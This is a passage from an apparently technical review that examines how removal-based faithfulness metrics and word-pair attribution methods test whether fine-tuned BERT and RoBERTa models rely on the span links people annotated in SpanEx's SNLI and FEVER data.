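Removing the high-level spans does slightly more damage, but their score is about half as large. They cover all eight words, so removing them leaves an empty input, and an even guess among three labels would give 0.33. The score averages the total fall of 0.59 over eight words, so it cannot exceed 0.074, however much each word matters.

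The same arithmetic applies to the real data, where antonym spans average 1.09 words at the low level and 4.43 at the high level in SNLI, and 1.42 and 6.48 in FEVER. The same fall in confidence would therefore give a score four to five times smaller at the high level, even if every word in the longer spans mattered. Ray Choudhury and colleagues find lower scores at the high level and suggest that the longer spans contain extraneous words. That may well be true, but the lower scores are not evidence of it. It is safer to compare each level with baselines of the same length than with the other level.

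The division has the opposite effect on sufficiency. A lower sufficiency score is better, so a larger divisor makes an explanation look better. In the running pair, the high-level spans cover all eight words, so keeping them keeps the whole input, and the drop in confidence is zero even before dividing.

Other ways of handling length also have drawbacks. Carton and colleagues divide comprehensiveness by the drop that an empty input causes. The four low-level words then score 0.57/0.59, or 0.97, which seems to reflect their importance more fairly. But this measure doesn't discourage padding, and, as they point out, an explanation that consists of the entire text does well on both tests. Sun and colleagues match the lengths in advance by taking enough top-ranked pieces from each explanation to change the same number of words. This works for methods that rank their output, but not for human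 annotations, which are unranked.

### The two baselines

A fall of 0.1425 per word means little on its own, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues compare the annotated pairs with two kinds of made-up pairs, matched to the annotations in number and length. A Random Phrase pair has a random span from each text. A Part Phrase pair has one annotated span and a random span from the other text.

If removing annotated pairs does no more damage than removing Random Phrase pairs, the model does not especially depend on the spans people cite. Beating this baseline is fairly easy because random spans often fall on words like "are" or "a", which matter little to almost any model. A general preference for nouns and verbs could be enough. Part Phrase is harder to beat because one span in each pair is already an annotated one, so beating it suggests that the other annotated span matters too.

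The result of comparing a human pair with a Part Phrase pair depends on which half of the Part Phrase pair is random. For the model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "walking", removing the human pair, "running" and "walking", eliminates the prediction. Removing "running" and a random hypothesis word usually has no effect, because the random word usually isn't "walking". The human pair therefore has a much larger effect, even though this model ignores the premise. Removing "walking" and a random premise word does exactly as much damage as removing the human pair, which shows that the model ignores the premise. The main results for SpanEx use random hypothesis spans. Ray Choudhury and colleagues report the results for random premise spans in an appendix and describe the trends as similar.

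A model can pass both versions of the test without connecting the words as people do. For the model that counts words missing from the other text, removing "women" and "men" lowers the count from four to two. Removing "women" and the hypothesis's "Two" leaves the count at four, because the premise's "Two" no longer has a match. So removing the annotated pair does more damage on average than removing the mixed one.

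### Testing for a connection

Two spans interact if the effect of one depends on the presence of the other. Removing both together cannot reveal this. The test needs the model's confidence $f$ in four conditions:

$$I = f(\text{both kept}) - f(\text{premise words removed}) - f(\text{hypothesis words removed}) + f(\text{both removed})$$

Experimenters use the same difference of differences to check whether two treatments work better together than their separate effects would predict.

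Suppose the four values for the running pair are 0.92, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.35. Without any of the contrasting words, confidence is 0.35. Restoring only "women" and "running" raises it by 0.20, to 0.55, and restoring only "men" and "walking" raises it by 0.25, to 0.60. If these gains added up, confidence with all four words would be 0.80. It is 0.92, and the extra 0.12 is $I$, the part of the gain that appears only when both sides are present.

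Very different models can start at 0.92 and end at 0.35:

| What the model does | Premise words removed | Hypothesis words removed | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly combines the two sides | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Adds up separate contributions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Uses the hypothesis words only | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Needs both sides | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Is satisfied with either side | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.57 |

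Comprehensiveness is 0.57 in every row.

A nonzero $I$ still needs careful interpretation, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If the word-counting model starts at 0.35 and the unmatched words on each side add 1.5 to its log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, one side alone raises its probability to 0.71 and both raise it to 0.92. This gives $I = -0.15$ even though the model only adds. In log-odds, its interaction is exactly zero, whereas the running example still has a positive interaction of about 1.2. It therefore makes sense to run the test on both scales.

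The test also treats each side as a block, so it cannot show whether the model links "women" to "men" or to "walking". To show that, someone would have to repeat the test on single pairs of words and find a larger interaction in the pairs that people mark. Even that result would not show that the model treats "women" and "men" as opposites.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues report the effects of removing both spans and of keeping only those spans. Part Phrase roughly approximates the one-sided conditions, but it also deletes a random span. Their tests can therefore support the claim that models rely on the words people connect, but not the stronger claim that models connect those words.

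Carton and colleagues detect dependence between words with less computation. They remove a growing random share of a rationale's words and return them to the rest of the text. If the words work only in combination, removing a few quickly lowers the rationale's sufficiency, but returning those few to the remaining text does little to restore the model's prediction, so comprehensiveness declines slowly. Human rationales in e-SNLI mostly follow this pattern, which is consistent with the idea that NLI depends on combinations of words but does not identify the combinations.

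### Damaged sentences

Without its contrasting words, the running pair reads "Two are" and "Two are". SNLI contains no examples like this, and critics of removal tests have long objected that a model's confidence may fall because the input is strange rather than because information is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs restating. For one particular trained model, there is no doubt that removing the words changed the prediction. But training never taught the model how to respond to such inputs, so its response depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights. The authors imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token and looks at the new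 prediction. The training data contain no masks, so every importance score depends on a prediction the model had no chance to learn. Yet people who read the scores expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

The way words are removed makes some difference. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80% of words at random and compared five removal methods by how much accuracy remained. The two best methods were to stop the network from attending to the removed words and to replace them with the mask token. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the next method by up to 1.61 points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. Averaging the prediction over likely substitutes for the missing words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method.

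Their main remedy is to train on damaged text. For every training input, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact inputs by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on damaged ones by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the explanation scores, which the table gives for their best search method. That method tries many sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. Scores are on a scale of 100, and lower sufficiency is better.

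| | Comprehensiveness, ordinary BERT | Comprehensiveness, retrained | Sufficiency, ordinary BERT | Sufficiency, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.95 | 86.18 | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| FEVER | 37.72 | 24.07 | −2.04 | −3.66 |

A negative sufficiency score means that the model was more confident with a fragment than with the full text. On SNLI, this happened with the ordinary model and stopped after retraining. Hase and colleagues explain that when inputs are unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find a set of words that pushes confidence close to 0 or 1. Scores from an ordinary model can therefore make an explanation look better than it is, especially one found by searching.

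Retraining produces a different model, so the scores describe the retrained model rather than the original. For tasks with two texts, it may also teach the model to guess from partial clues. Most random fragments of an NLI pair do not determine the label, but the model has to label them anyway, so it learns to rely on clues such as the single word "walking" in the hypothesis. Researchers run these tests partly to detect this kind of guessing.

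Removing random spans also damages the text, so SpanEx's baselines partly control for this damage without retraining the model. They can't fully control for it because the kind of damage depends on which words are removed. Deleting "are" from both sentences leaves something like a newspaper headline, while deleting "women" and "men" leaves the sentences without subjects.

Zhao and Aletras propose a softer kind of removal. They delete a random share of the entries in each word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance score. A word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its entries in the comprehensiveness test and keeps about 80% in the sufficiency test. To compare the soft and hard versions, they counted how often each metric rated a real attribution above a random one for the same text:

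| | Hard removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft removal does better than hard removal, but the scores are disappointing given that a coin toss would score 0.5. More than half the time, the hard versions rated the random explanation at least as high as the other one. The figures don't transfer directly, because none of the four datasets was SNLI or FEVER and the comparison assumes that the attribution methods are more faithful than chance. Soft removal also needs an importance score for every word, which SpanEx doesn't have. The share of annotators who marked a word could be used instead, but that would treat agreement among people as importance.

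### Scores that depend on the model

Even a perfect explanation gets different scores for different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with small artificial models that take four features. One model adds 0.7 to its output if features 1 and 2 are both present and 0.3 if features 3 and 4 are both present. The other has the same weights but needs only one feature from each pair. The score is the average fall in output as features are removed one at a time, and the paper removes them in the order that makes it highest. For the model that needs both features in a pair, the output has fallen by 0.7 after the first removal and by 1 after each later one, so the highest possible score is 0.925. For the model that needs only one, the falls are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so the highest possible score is 0.6.

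The example pair contrasts "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", and either contrast is enough for a contradiction. An annotator may link only "women" with "men", as SpanEx's rules allow. If those two words are removed, a model that uses both contrasts can still compare "running" with "walking", so its confidence may hardly change. The score would then suggest that the annotator's reason played no part in the model's decision, even though it did.

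Trained networks differ just as widely. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC averaged around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the former and poor for the latter. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could reach for that model and input:

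$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering of the words, and twelve words can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways. An approximate search takes about ten minutes for an input of 512 tokens, the most that BERT accepts.

Rescaling mostly affects comparisons between models. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after rescaling using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. For models trained on SNLI, the correlation was 0.71 for comprehensiveness and 1.0 for sufficiency. For models that sort news by topic, it was 0.25 for comprehensiveness. They consider rescaling unnecessary only for ranking explanations of the same model.

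This problem has less effect on SpanEx's central comparison, between annotated and random spans, because that comparison can be made within one model. Concluding from raw scores that BERT follows human reasons more closely than RoBERTa would be riskier. Comparing contradictions with entailments is also risky, because the limits vary from input to input. The rescaling requires a ranking of the words, which SpanEx's annotations don't provide, but a similar method would work for unranked sets of words. The pair in the running example has only 70 possible sets of four words, so one could test them all and see where the annotated set falls between the worst and the best.

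### When human reasons score badly

Carton and colleagues applied these tests to human rationales in six datasets, including e-SNLI and FEVER, and found that the rationales often score poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers, so a more accurate model can appear less similar to humans on this measure.

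The annotations are partly at fault. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The annotators marked a sentence beginning "It was released on July 1, 1997" as evidence but left out the sentence before it, which names the album. This evidence has a sufficiency of 0.005 by Carton's definition, where 1 is best.

Other cases are harder to blame on the annotators. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" on it in the hypothesis, and the annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying". Removing these two words overturned the model's prediction (comprehensiveness 0.999), and so did keeping only them (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues think the model had not learned the rule that people would apply. Two bare verbs may also be too unlike a pair of sentences for the model to handle.

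To separate these explanations, they trained RoBERTa on the rationales alone. When tested on e-SNLI rationales, this model was considerably more accurate than one trained on full texts, which suggests that much of the low sufficiency came from the unfamiliar format. Part of the gain may be spurious, though, because workers could not highlight premise words in neutral pairs, so a model trained on the highlights could recognise those pairs by the empty premise.

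Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, argue that sufficiency reflects the words left out more than the rationale, and rename it "contextual impact". They tested four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on several datasets. Deleting the other words and masking them gave similar scores, so the choice between them matters little here. On e-SNLI, BERT's score was very different from those of the other three models, although all four saw the same rationales. Overall, the models were right more often on the tenth of instances where the context had the greatest impact than on the tenth where it had the least, although the researchers had expected models to do best where the rationale was nearly enough by itself.

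A poor sufficiency score for the four contrasting words in the running pair could therefore mean that the model needs "Two" and "are" to recognise the sentences as parallel descriptions of one scene, which would be reasonable, or that it depends on a clue no annotator marked. Kamp and colleagues warn that a shortcut in the surrounding words can produce the same score even when the rationale is informative. Comprehensiveness helps to some extent. In the couch example, its value of 0.999 shows that the model depended on "sits" and "laying", and the low sufficiency shows that it also needed other words.

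## What the removal tests found in six fine-tuned models

Ray Choudhury and colleagues ran these tests on four versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa. Both models come in base and large sizes, and each size of BERT has a cased version, which distinguishes capital letters, and an uncased version, which ignores them. They fine-tuned three models of each type with different numbers of passes through the data, saw little difference on the test set, and kept the best of the three. They then removed or kept the annotated spans in SpanEx's test instances, one relation at a time, and averaged the scores over models and annotators.

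A model that decides as the annotators do should depend most on the relations that the annotation rules tie to each label: antonyms for a contradiction, synonyms and hypernyms in the hypothesis for an entailment, and hypernyms in the premise and danglers in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. These are the "relevant" relations below. Because they come from the rules, the experiment partly tests whether natural logic identifies the words that affect a model's predictions.

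### Contradictions and neutral pairs in SNLI

The table gives comprehensiveness per removed word, so higher numbers mean that the model depended more on those words.

| | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, low level | antonym 0.215 | hypernym 0.105, dangler 0.049 | hypernym 0.058, synonym 0.043 |
| Relevant, high level | antonym 0.088 | hypernym 0.060, dangler 0.029 | hypernym 0.031, synonym 0.029 |
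| Best other relation, low level | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Part Phrase | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| Random Phrase | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

The antonym result is the clearest in the study. On average, each annotator marked about one low-level antonym pair per contradiction, usually two words such as "women" and "men". At a score of 0.215 per word, deleting both lowered the models' probability by about 0.43. Length can't explain this effect, because low-level synonyms and hypernyms are just as short, yet removing them from contradictions scored only 0.009 to 0.020.

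However, length may explain much of the gap between the low-level spans and the baselines. Ray Choudhury and colleagues report that relevant low-level spans score higher than Random Phrase for all six labels (three in each dataset) and higher than Part Phrase for all but SNLI entailment. They write that they matched the baselines to the annotations in length, but their appendix gives only one set of baseline scores per label and lists it under the high level. If they compared the low-level spans with those same scores, they were comparing one-word spans with random spans about four times as long, and dividing by the number of words would favour the shorter spans. Low-level antonyms score 4.4 times as high as Part Phrase, which is close to the ratio in length between high-level and low-level antonym spans (4.1).

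The high-level rows are a safer comparison. High-level antonyms score 0.088, against 0.049 for Part Phrase, and high-level hypernyms in neutral pairs score 0.060, against 0.036. For these two labels, the models depend more on the spans people cite than on random text of similar length. High-level danglers in neutral pairs are the exception, scoring below both baselines.

The scores are divided by span length, so multiplying them by the average length estimates the total drop in confidence. Removing one antonym pair lowers confidence by roughly 0.47 at the low level and 0.78 at the high level. These estimates are crude, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages, but they suggest that removing the longer spans lowers confidence more in total, even though their score is less than half as large.

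The Part Phrase and Random Phrase baselines differ only in whether they delete a marked or a random span from the premise, so comparing them hints at which text the models were using. For contradictions, deleting the marked span instead of the random one raises the score only from 0.043 to 0.049. The rise would probably be bigger if the models were comparing the two texts, since "Two men are walking" contradicts nothing once the premise has lost the words it conflicts with. Much of the advantage of the annotated pairs may therefore come from their hypothesis half. This evidence is weak because the marked span in Part Phrase need not come from an antonym pair, and because a random span of four or five words often covers the important part of a short hypothesis.

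### Why entailment looks different

For SNLI entailments, the annotated pairs did worse than Part Phrase at both levels, and low-level synonyms did no better than random text (0.043 against 0.042). At the low level, the models depended most on danglers in the hypothesis, words the annotators had not linked to anything. Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat this as an exception to the general agreement between models and people. On its face, the result means that a model depends no more on an annotated span when that span is paired with its partner.

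But a model that reasoned exactly as people do might produce the same result. For example, the premise "Two women are running" entails the hypothesis "Two people are moving". Deleting "women" and "people" leaves "Two are running" and "Two are moving", and the first still entails the second. Removing a matched pair takes away a claim along with its support, so the label stays the same. Part Phrase might instead delete "women" from the premise and "moving" from the hypothesis, leaving "Two are running" and "Two people are". Nothing then supports "people", since the two runners could be dogs. A careful reader should lose more confidence in this case than in the first, as the models did.

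The entailment scores also provide better evidence that the models read the premise. Deleting a marked premise span gives a score of 0.076, compared with 0.042 for a random span. If the models ignored the premise, the two scores would be the same.

Contradictions and neutral pairs don't have this problem. Deleting both halves of a contrast removes the contradiction, and deleting "are running" and "are running for a bus" removes the extra detail that made the pair neutral. In those cases the label should change, so one would expect confidence to fall in a model that reasons well.

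The test that keeps only the annotated spans suits entailment better, because "women running" still supports "people moving". The relevant relations did well, with sufficiency scores (lower is better) of 0.010 to 0.018, compared with 0.029 for Part Phrase and 0.032 for Random Phrase. But a model that only checked how many hypothesis words had a similar word in the premise would also do well, and it would lose confidence when Part Phrase left "people" without a similar word in the premise. So the entailment results don't count heavily against human-like reasoning, but they don't distinguish it from word matching.

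### Fact verification

At the low level, FEVER looks much like SNLI. Antonyms ranked first among the relations for refuted claims, and hypernyms in the premise ranked first when there was not enough information. For supported claims, hypernyms in the hypothesis ranked first with 0.123, and synonyms scored half as much (0.061). Removing a matched pair therefore hurts in FEVER, unlike in SNLI, probably because a FEVER claim holds a single fact and deleting it may leave nothing to support.

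At the high level, the result reverses. Part Phrase ranked first for all three FEVER labels, ahead of every relation that people had annotated. Ray Choudhury and colleagues attribute this to the extraneous words in the high-level spans. One of many examples in the version of SpanEx on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, pairs the claim "Annie is a car" with evidence describing *Annie* as a 2014 American musical comedy-drama film. At the low level, all three annotators linked "film" with "car". At the high level, two of them linked "is a 2014 American musical comedy-drama film" with "is a car", using ten words instead of two for the same contrast. If removing either pair lowered the model's confidence by 0.80, the low-level pair would score 0.40 per word and the high-level pair 0.08.

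This accounts for the drop from one level to the other, but it doesn't explain why the baselines scored higher than the annotations. Part Phrase spans are supposed to be as long as the annotated ones, and a random span should contain at least as many irrelevant words as one that a person chose. Part of the explanation is that the claims are short. "Annie is a car" contains only two runs of three words, "Annie is a" and "is a car", so a random span of the right length will be the annotated span half the time. With so much overlap, the baseline and the annotation should score about the same, so the overlap doesn't explain why the baseline scored higher.

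### Two models that failed on the annotated instances

The FEVER averages also include two models that did poorly on the task itself, the cased versions of BERT-base and BERT-large. They reached F1 scores of 86.2% and 87.2% on the full test set, but 68.9% and 46.8% on the instances in SpanEx. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers for a label that are correct with the share of that label's instances it finds.) The other models scored above 83% on those instances, except RoBERTa-base, which scored 81.1%. The two cased BERT models also depended least on the relevant low-level spans in refuted and not-enough-information claims, and RoBERTa-base had a poor score on not-enough-information claims. The six models differed little on SNLI.

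Ray Choudhury and colleagues read this as further support for their view that the models that do badly are the ones that make little use of what people consider relevant. The scores fit that reading, but they would look much the same if wrong answers were causing the low scores. Comprehensiveness measures how far a model's confidence in its own label falls when words are deleted, whether or not that label is correct. In another SpanEx instance, the claim says Natasha Lyonne was born in 1995, and the evidence says 1979. If a model wrongly answers "supports", deleting the two years removes the evidence against its answer, so its confidence may not fall at all and could even rise. A model that gets half of its instances wrong will therefore tend to have low scores on the relevant spans, whatever it does on the instances it gets right. Scoring the correctly labelled instances separately would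 show how much of the gap remains.

The drop in F1 is also strange, and the paper doesn't explain it. SpanEx's instances are a random sample of the test claims with a single evidence sentence, so a model that scores 87% on the whole test set should score within a few points of that on them. A fall to 46.8%, not far above guessing among three labels, suggests that the two evaluations differed in some way, such as how the text was formatted. In the published data, the evidence starts with the title of its Wikipedia page in square brackets and keeps its capital letters. Either feature could lower a cased model's score if its training data looked different, but RoBERTa also distinguishes capitals and did much better.

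Apart from these problems, the comparison relies on raw scores. Edin and colleagues find that the limits on such scores can differ even between two models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting points. They argue that earlier studies comparing unnormalised scores across models may need to be re-examined, and that concern applies to this comparison too. With six models, two of which may have been given unfamiliar input, it adds little evidence that better models reason more like people.

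### Combining the three measures

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy often give conflicting results, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues also ranked the relations by each measure. The table shows the rank of the best relevant relation on each measure, where 1 is best. The high-level rankings include the two baselines, but the low-level rankings do not.

| | Level | Compre-hensiveness | Sufficiency | Post-hoc accuracy | Number ranked |
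|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI contradiction | low | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| | high | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| SNLI neutral | low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| | high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| SNLI entailment | low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | high | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| FEVER refuted | low | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| | high | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| FEVER supported | low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | high | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| FEVER not enough information | low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
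| | high | 2 | 3 or 7 | 1 | 7 |

According to the paper's summary, a relevant relation came first in 64% of the 36 cases, was in the better half in 31%, and was not found relevant in 5%. One cell is uncertain because the sufficiency rank for high-level FEVER claims with not enough information differs between two tables. It is 1/7 in the main table, the worst possible because lower scores are better, but 5/7 in the appendix, the third best. The percentages match the appendix. With the main table's figure, they would be 64%, 28% and 8%.

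Random rankings would put a relevant relation first about 30% of the time, averaged over all the rows. The models do much better, at 64%, but the gap is smaller than that figure suggests on its own. Entailment and neutral each have two relevant relations, and only the better-ranked one counts in the table. At the low level, an entailment has only four relations to rank, so a relevant one would come first half the time by chance. Counting the better of two probably also explains why a relevant relation comes first on low-level comprehensiveness for five of the six labels in the table, while the text reports that relevant relations beat the others for four.

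Some of the disappointing ranks are based on very few annotations, so they are weak evidence. On refuted claims at the low level, antonyms ranked fifth of six by post-hoc accuracy, but the top-ranked relation, hypernyms in the premise, has only ten annotations there. That relation also ranked above antonyms on sufficiency at both levels, with ten annotations at the low level and 18 at the high level. On supported claims at the high level, danglers in the claim ranked first by post-hoc accuracy, with only nine annotations.

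Ray Choudhury and colleagues add that comprehensiveness and sufficiency align well, differing strongly in 4% of cases and moderately in 13%. They seem to have divided by 24, the number of individual ranks, but there are only twelve pairs of ranks to compare. One pair differs strongly (high-level SNLI entailment, ranked fifth on one measure and first on the other) and three differ moderately, or 8% and 25% of the pairs.

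### Spans that all the annotators marked

Finally, Ray Choudhury and colleagues grouped the relevant pairs by whether one, two or all three annotators had marked them, and found that comprehensiveness was higher for pairs that more annotators had marked. They conclude that the models share humans' inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some ways of solving a problem over others.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require any shared bias, is that some texts offer only one reason for the label. In the claim about Natasha Lyonne's birth, the only conflict is between 1979 and 1995. All three annotators linked the two years, and a model that correctly answers "refutes" has little else to rely on. In the running pair, annotators can choose either of two contrasts, so their agreement may be low. Each contrast may also have low comprehensiveness, because the other still supports the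 label when one is removed.

The model that counts unmatched words would show the same pattern, even though it never compares "women" with "men". In the birth claim, removing the two years leaves no word in the claim that is missing from the evidence. In the running pair, removing one contrast leaves two of the four unmatched words. So although this model reasons nothing like the annotators, it would depend more on the pair that they all marked.

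*Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) offers some indirect support for treating concentrated reasons as a special case, in which the part of the sentence people highlight tends to decide the label. It describes a system that learns labels for separate spans of the hypothesis, partly from the words highlighted in e-SNLI. The system gives a span the label of the whole pair only if the span contains all the highlighted words. It does not use highlights scattered over the sentence, because only single-span highlights consistently matched the labels the spans should have.

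The length of the marked words also affects these results. For the claim that *Designated Survivor* is a television show, two annotators linked "series" with "show" and the third linked "television series" with "television show". Under exact matching, the third annotator's pair counts as marked by only one person. It is also twice as long, so the same fall in the model's confidence gives it half the score.

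The effect is also much better supported for some labels than for others. All three annotators marked the same low-level antonym pair 329 times in SNLI and 406 times in FEVER. For low-level hypernyms in the premise, which matter most for neutral pairs, they did so 23 times in SNLI and twice in FEVER. The trend for contradictions may well be solid, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend for FEVER claims labeled "not enough information".

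To find evidence of a shared bias, researchers would need texts with several equally good reasons for the label. If annotators mostly chose one reason and models depended on the same one, the match could not be due to that reason being the only one available or more decisive than the others. Annotators marked different antonyms in many of SpanEx's contradictions, so researchers may be able to run part of this test on the existing data.

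### How far the main claim follows

According to the paper's introduction, the models rely on interactions "consistent with the human decision-making process". The results for SNLI contradictions and, to a lesser extent, neutral pairs support a more modest claim well, that words people link matter more to these models than other words do. The evidence for FEVER is weaker, since it holds only for short spans and may depend on an uneven comparison with longer baselines. Removing both spans is poorly suited to testing entailment.

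The paper goes further and concludes that the models have the human inductive bias because the annotated spans score higher than random ones. That doesn't follow, because a model that counts unmatched words, or reacts to "men" alone, could pass the same test. The annotations and code are public, so anyone could run the four-condition interaction test on the annotated pairs to find out whether these models connect the words or use each one separately.

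## How connections between two texts are extracted from a model

The removal tests start with links that people marked and measure how much a model depends on them. Researchers can also extract links from the model first and then compare them with the ones people marked. Most methods start by scoring pairs of words, which gives what Sun describes as a matrix of scores. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the part of the matrix that joins the two texts has 16 cells, one for each pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word. If a model connects the texts as people do, the cells for women–men and running–walking should stand out.

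### Scoring pairs of words

Attention weights require the least extra computation of the scores, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. To score the link between "women" and "men", Sun and colleagues average the weights in both directions from one head in the last layer. Attention weights have weaknesses as explanations. Each word's weights sum to 1, so they must be distributed somewhere even when no other word is relevant. A large weight on a value vector close to zero also moves hardly any information, and no weight shows whether a link supports or counts against the predicted label.

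Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often differ from other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that altering the weights for a single input does not show that a trained model would produce those weights. They added that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so neither settles the question for BERT.

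Shapley values measure the effect of words on the output directly. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when the word joins a set of other words, over all possible sets. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, extend this to pairs by counting only the sets that already contain a second word:

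$$E_{i\mid j} = \sum_{S\,:\,j\in S,\; i\notin S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the number of words and $u(S)$ is the model's output when it sees only the words in $S$. The score for a pair of words can depend on which word's influence is measured. In the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", "surprisingly" had no influence when "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. Sun and colleagues average the two scores to get one for the pair.

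Two words can have a high bivariate Shapley score without interacting. If only "women" and "men" can be removed from the text, the formula reduces to $E_{\text{women}\mid\text{men}} = \tfrac{1}{2}[u(\text{both}) - u(\text{men})]$. The table compares the averaged score with $I$, the interaction from the four-condition removal test, for five imaginary models. The first three columns of numbers give the confidence gained over a text with neither word.

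| What the model does | "women" only | "men" only | Both | Pair score | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Adds separate contributions | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Uses "women" only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Is satisfied with either word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Ignores both words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that needs both words correctly gets the highest score. But two models that never combine the words also get positive scores, because the pair's score includes some of a word's own effect. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows the same problem with the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, where half of the separate $x_1$ term is included in a pair score. The model for which either word is enough scores zero, as does the model that ignores both. Masoomi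 and colleagues treat a zero in both directions as a sign that two words are interchangeable, as "worst" and "awful" were in the review, but the pair score alone can't distinguish interchangeable words from irrelevant ones.

Shapley scores also take a lot of computation. The running example has only 256 subsets of words, but a pair of texts with 40 words has more than a trillion, so researchers estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. Even then, Masoomi and colleagues needed 207 seconds for each film review. An approximation called KernelSHAP was much faster and slightly less accurate. Sun and colleagues also used KernelSHAP, but still tested only 4,000 instances from each part of their datasets, largely because of the computation required. Every subset is also a damaged text of the kind that makes removal tests hard to interpret.

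Baniecki and colleagues propose a way to stop the leak. They compute a word's attribution, then measure how much it changes when other words are added or removed. For two words and Shapley value attributions, the influence of "men" on the attribution of "women" is exactly $I/2$. It is therefore zero for the two models that don't combine the words and negative for the model for which either word is enough. The procedure also works with attributions based on gradients or attention, although it requires recomputing the attribution for many subsets of the input.

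Layer-wise attention attribution scores the attention links by their effect on the prediction. It borrows from integrated gradients, a method that raises an input gradually from a neutral baseline to its real value and adds up the gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes) along the way. Here the attention weights play the part of the input. If $A$ is a table of attention weights and $p$ is the probability of the predicted label, the basic score for the link from word $i$ to word $j$ is

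$$s_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p(tA)}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\,dt$$

Sun and colleagues combine the resulting tables from all layers and average the two directions. The method needs gradients at several points for every layer, which takes more computation than reading the attention weights but doesn't require the model to process thousands of subsets.

This method's baseline is a network with no attention in that layer, which never occurs in training. In the upper layers, the vectors at the positions of "men" and "women" already contain information from the rest of the input, so the score for a link between them may not be due to those two words. Sun and colleagues found that deleting the word pairs this method ranked highest changed the model's prediction less often, in most cases, than deleting random words.

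### From word pairs to spans

Ray Choudhury and colleagues designed a method to extract links between phrases. It turns attention weights into ranked pairs of spans and needs no annotated examples.

The method uses only one head from the last layer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues decided against averaging the heads because different heads are supposed to capture different relations. Instead, they tried two ways of choosing the most important head.

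The first uses the classifier's weights. They cut the vector at the classification marker, $c$, into equal slices, one for each head. In the smaller BERT, this gives 12 slices of 64 entries. For the predicted label, they score head $j$ as

$$\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(c_{j,i})\,w_{j,i}$$

where $w_{j,i}$ is the classifier's weight for entry $i$ of the slice. The head with the highest score wins, so the choice can vary from one input to the next.

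The second method, scalar mix, freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on a weighted sum of the slices, $\sum_j \lambda_j c_j$. The head with the largest learned weight $\lambda_j$ is then used for every input.

Both assume that each slice of $c$ comes from one head, but in a standard transformer every entry of $c$ can depend on every head. This is because the layer multiplies the heads' combined outputs by another weight matrix and passes the result through a further network. The first formula also ignores the size of the entries. An entry of 0.1 with a weight of 3 adds 0.3 to the label's score, and an entry of 2 with a weight of 1 adds 2, but the formula counts them as 3 and 1. The chosen head may therefore not be the most important one.

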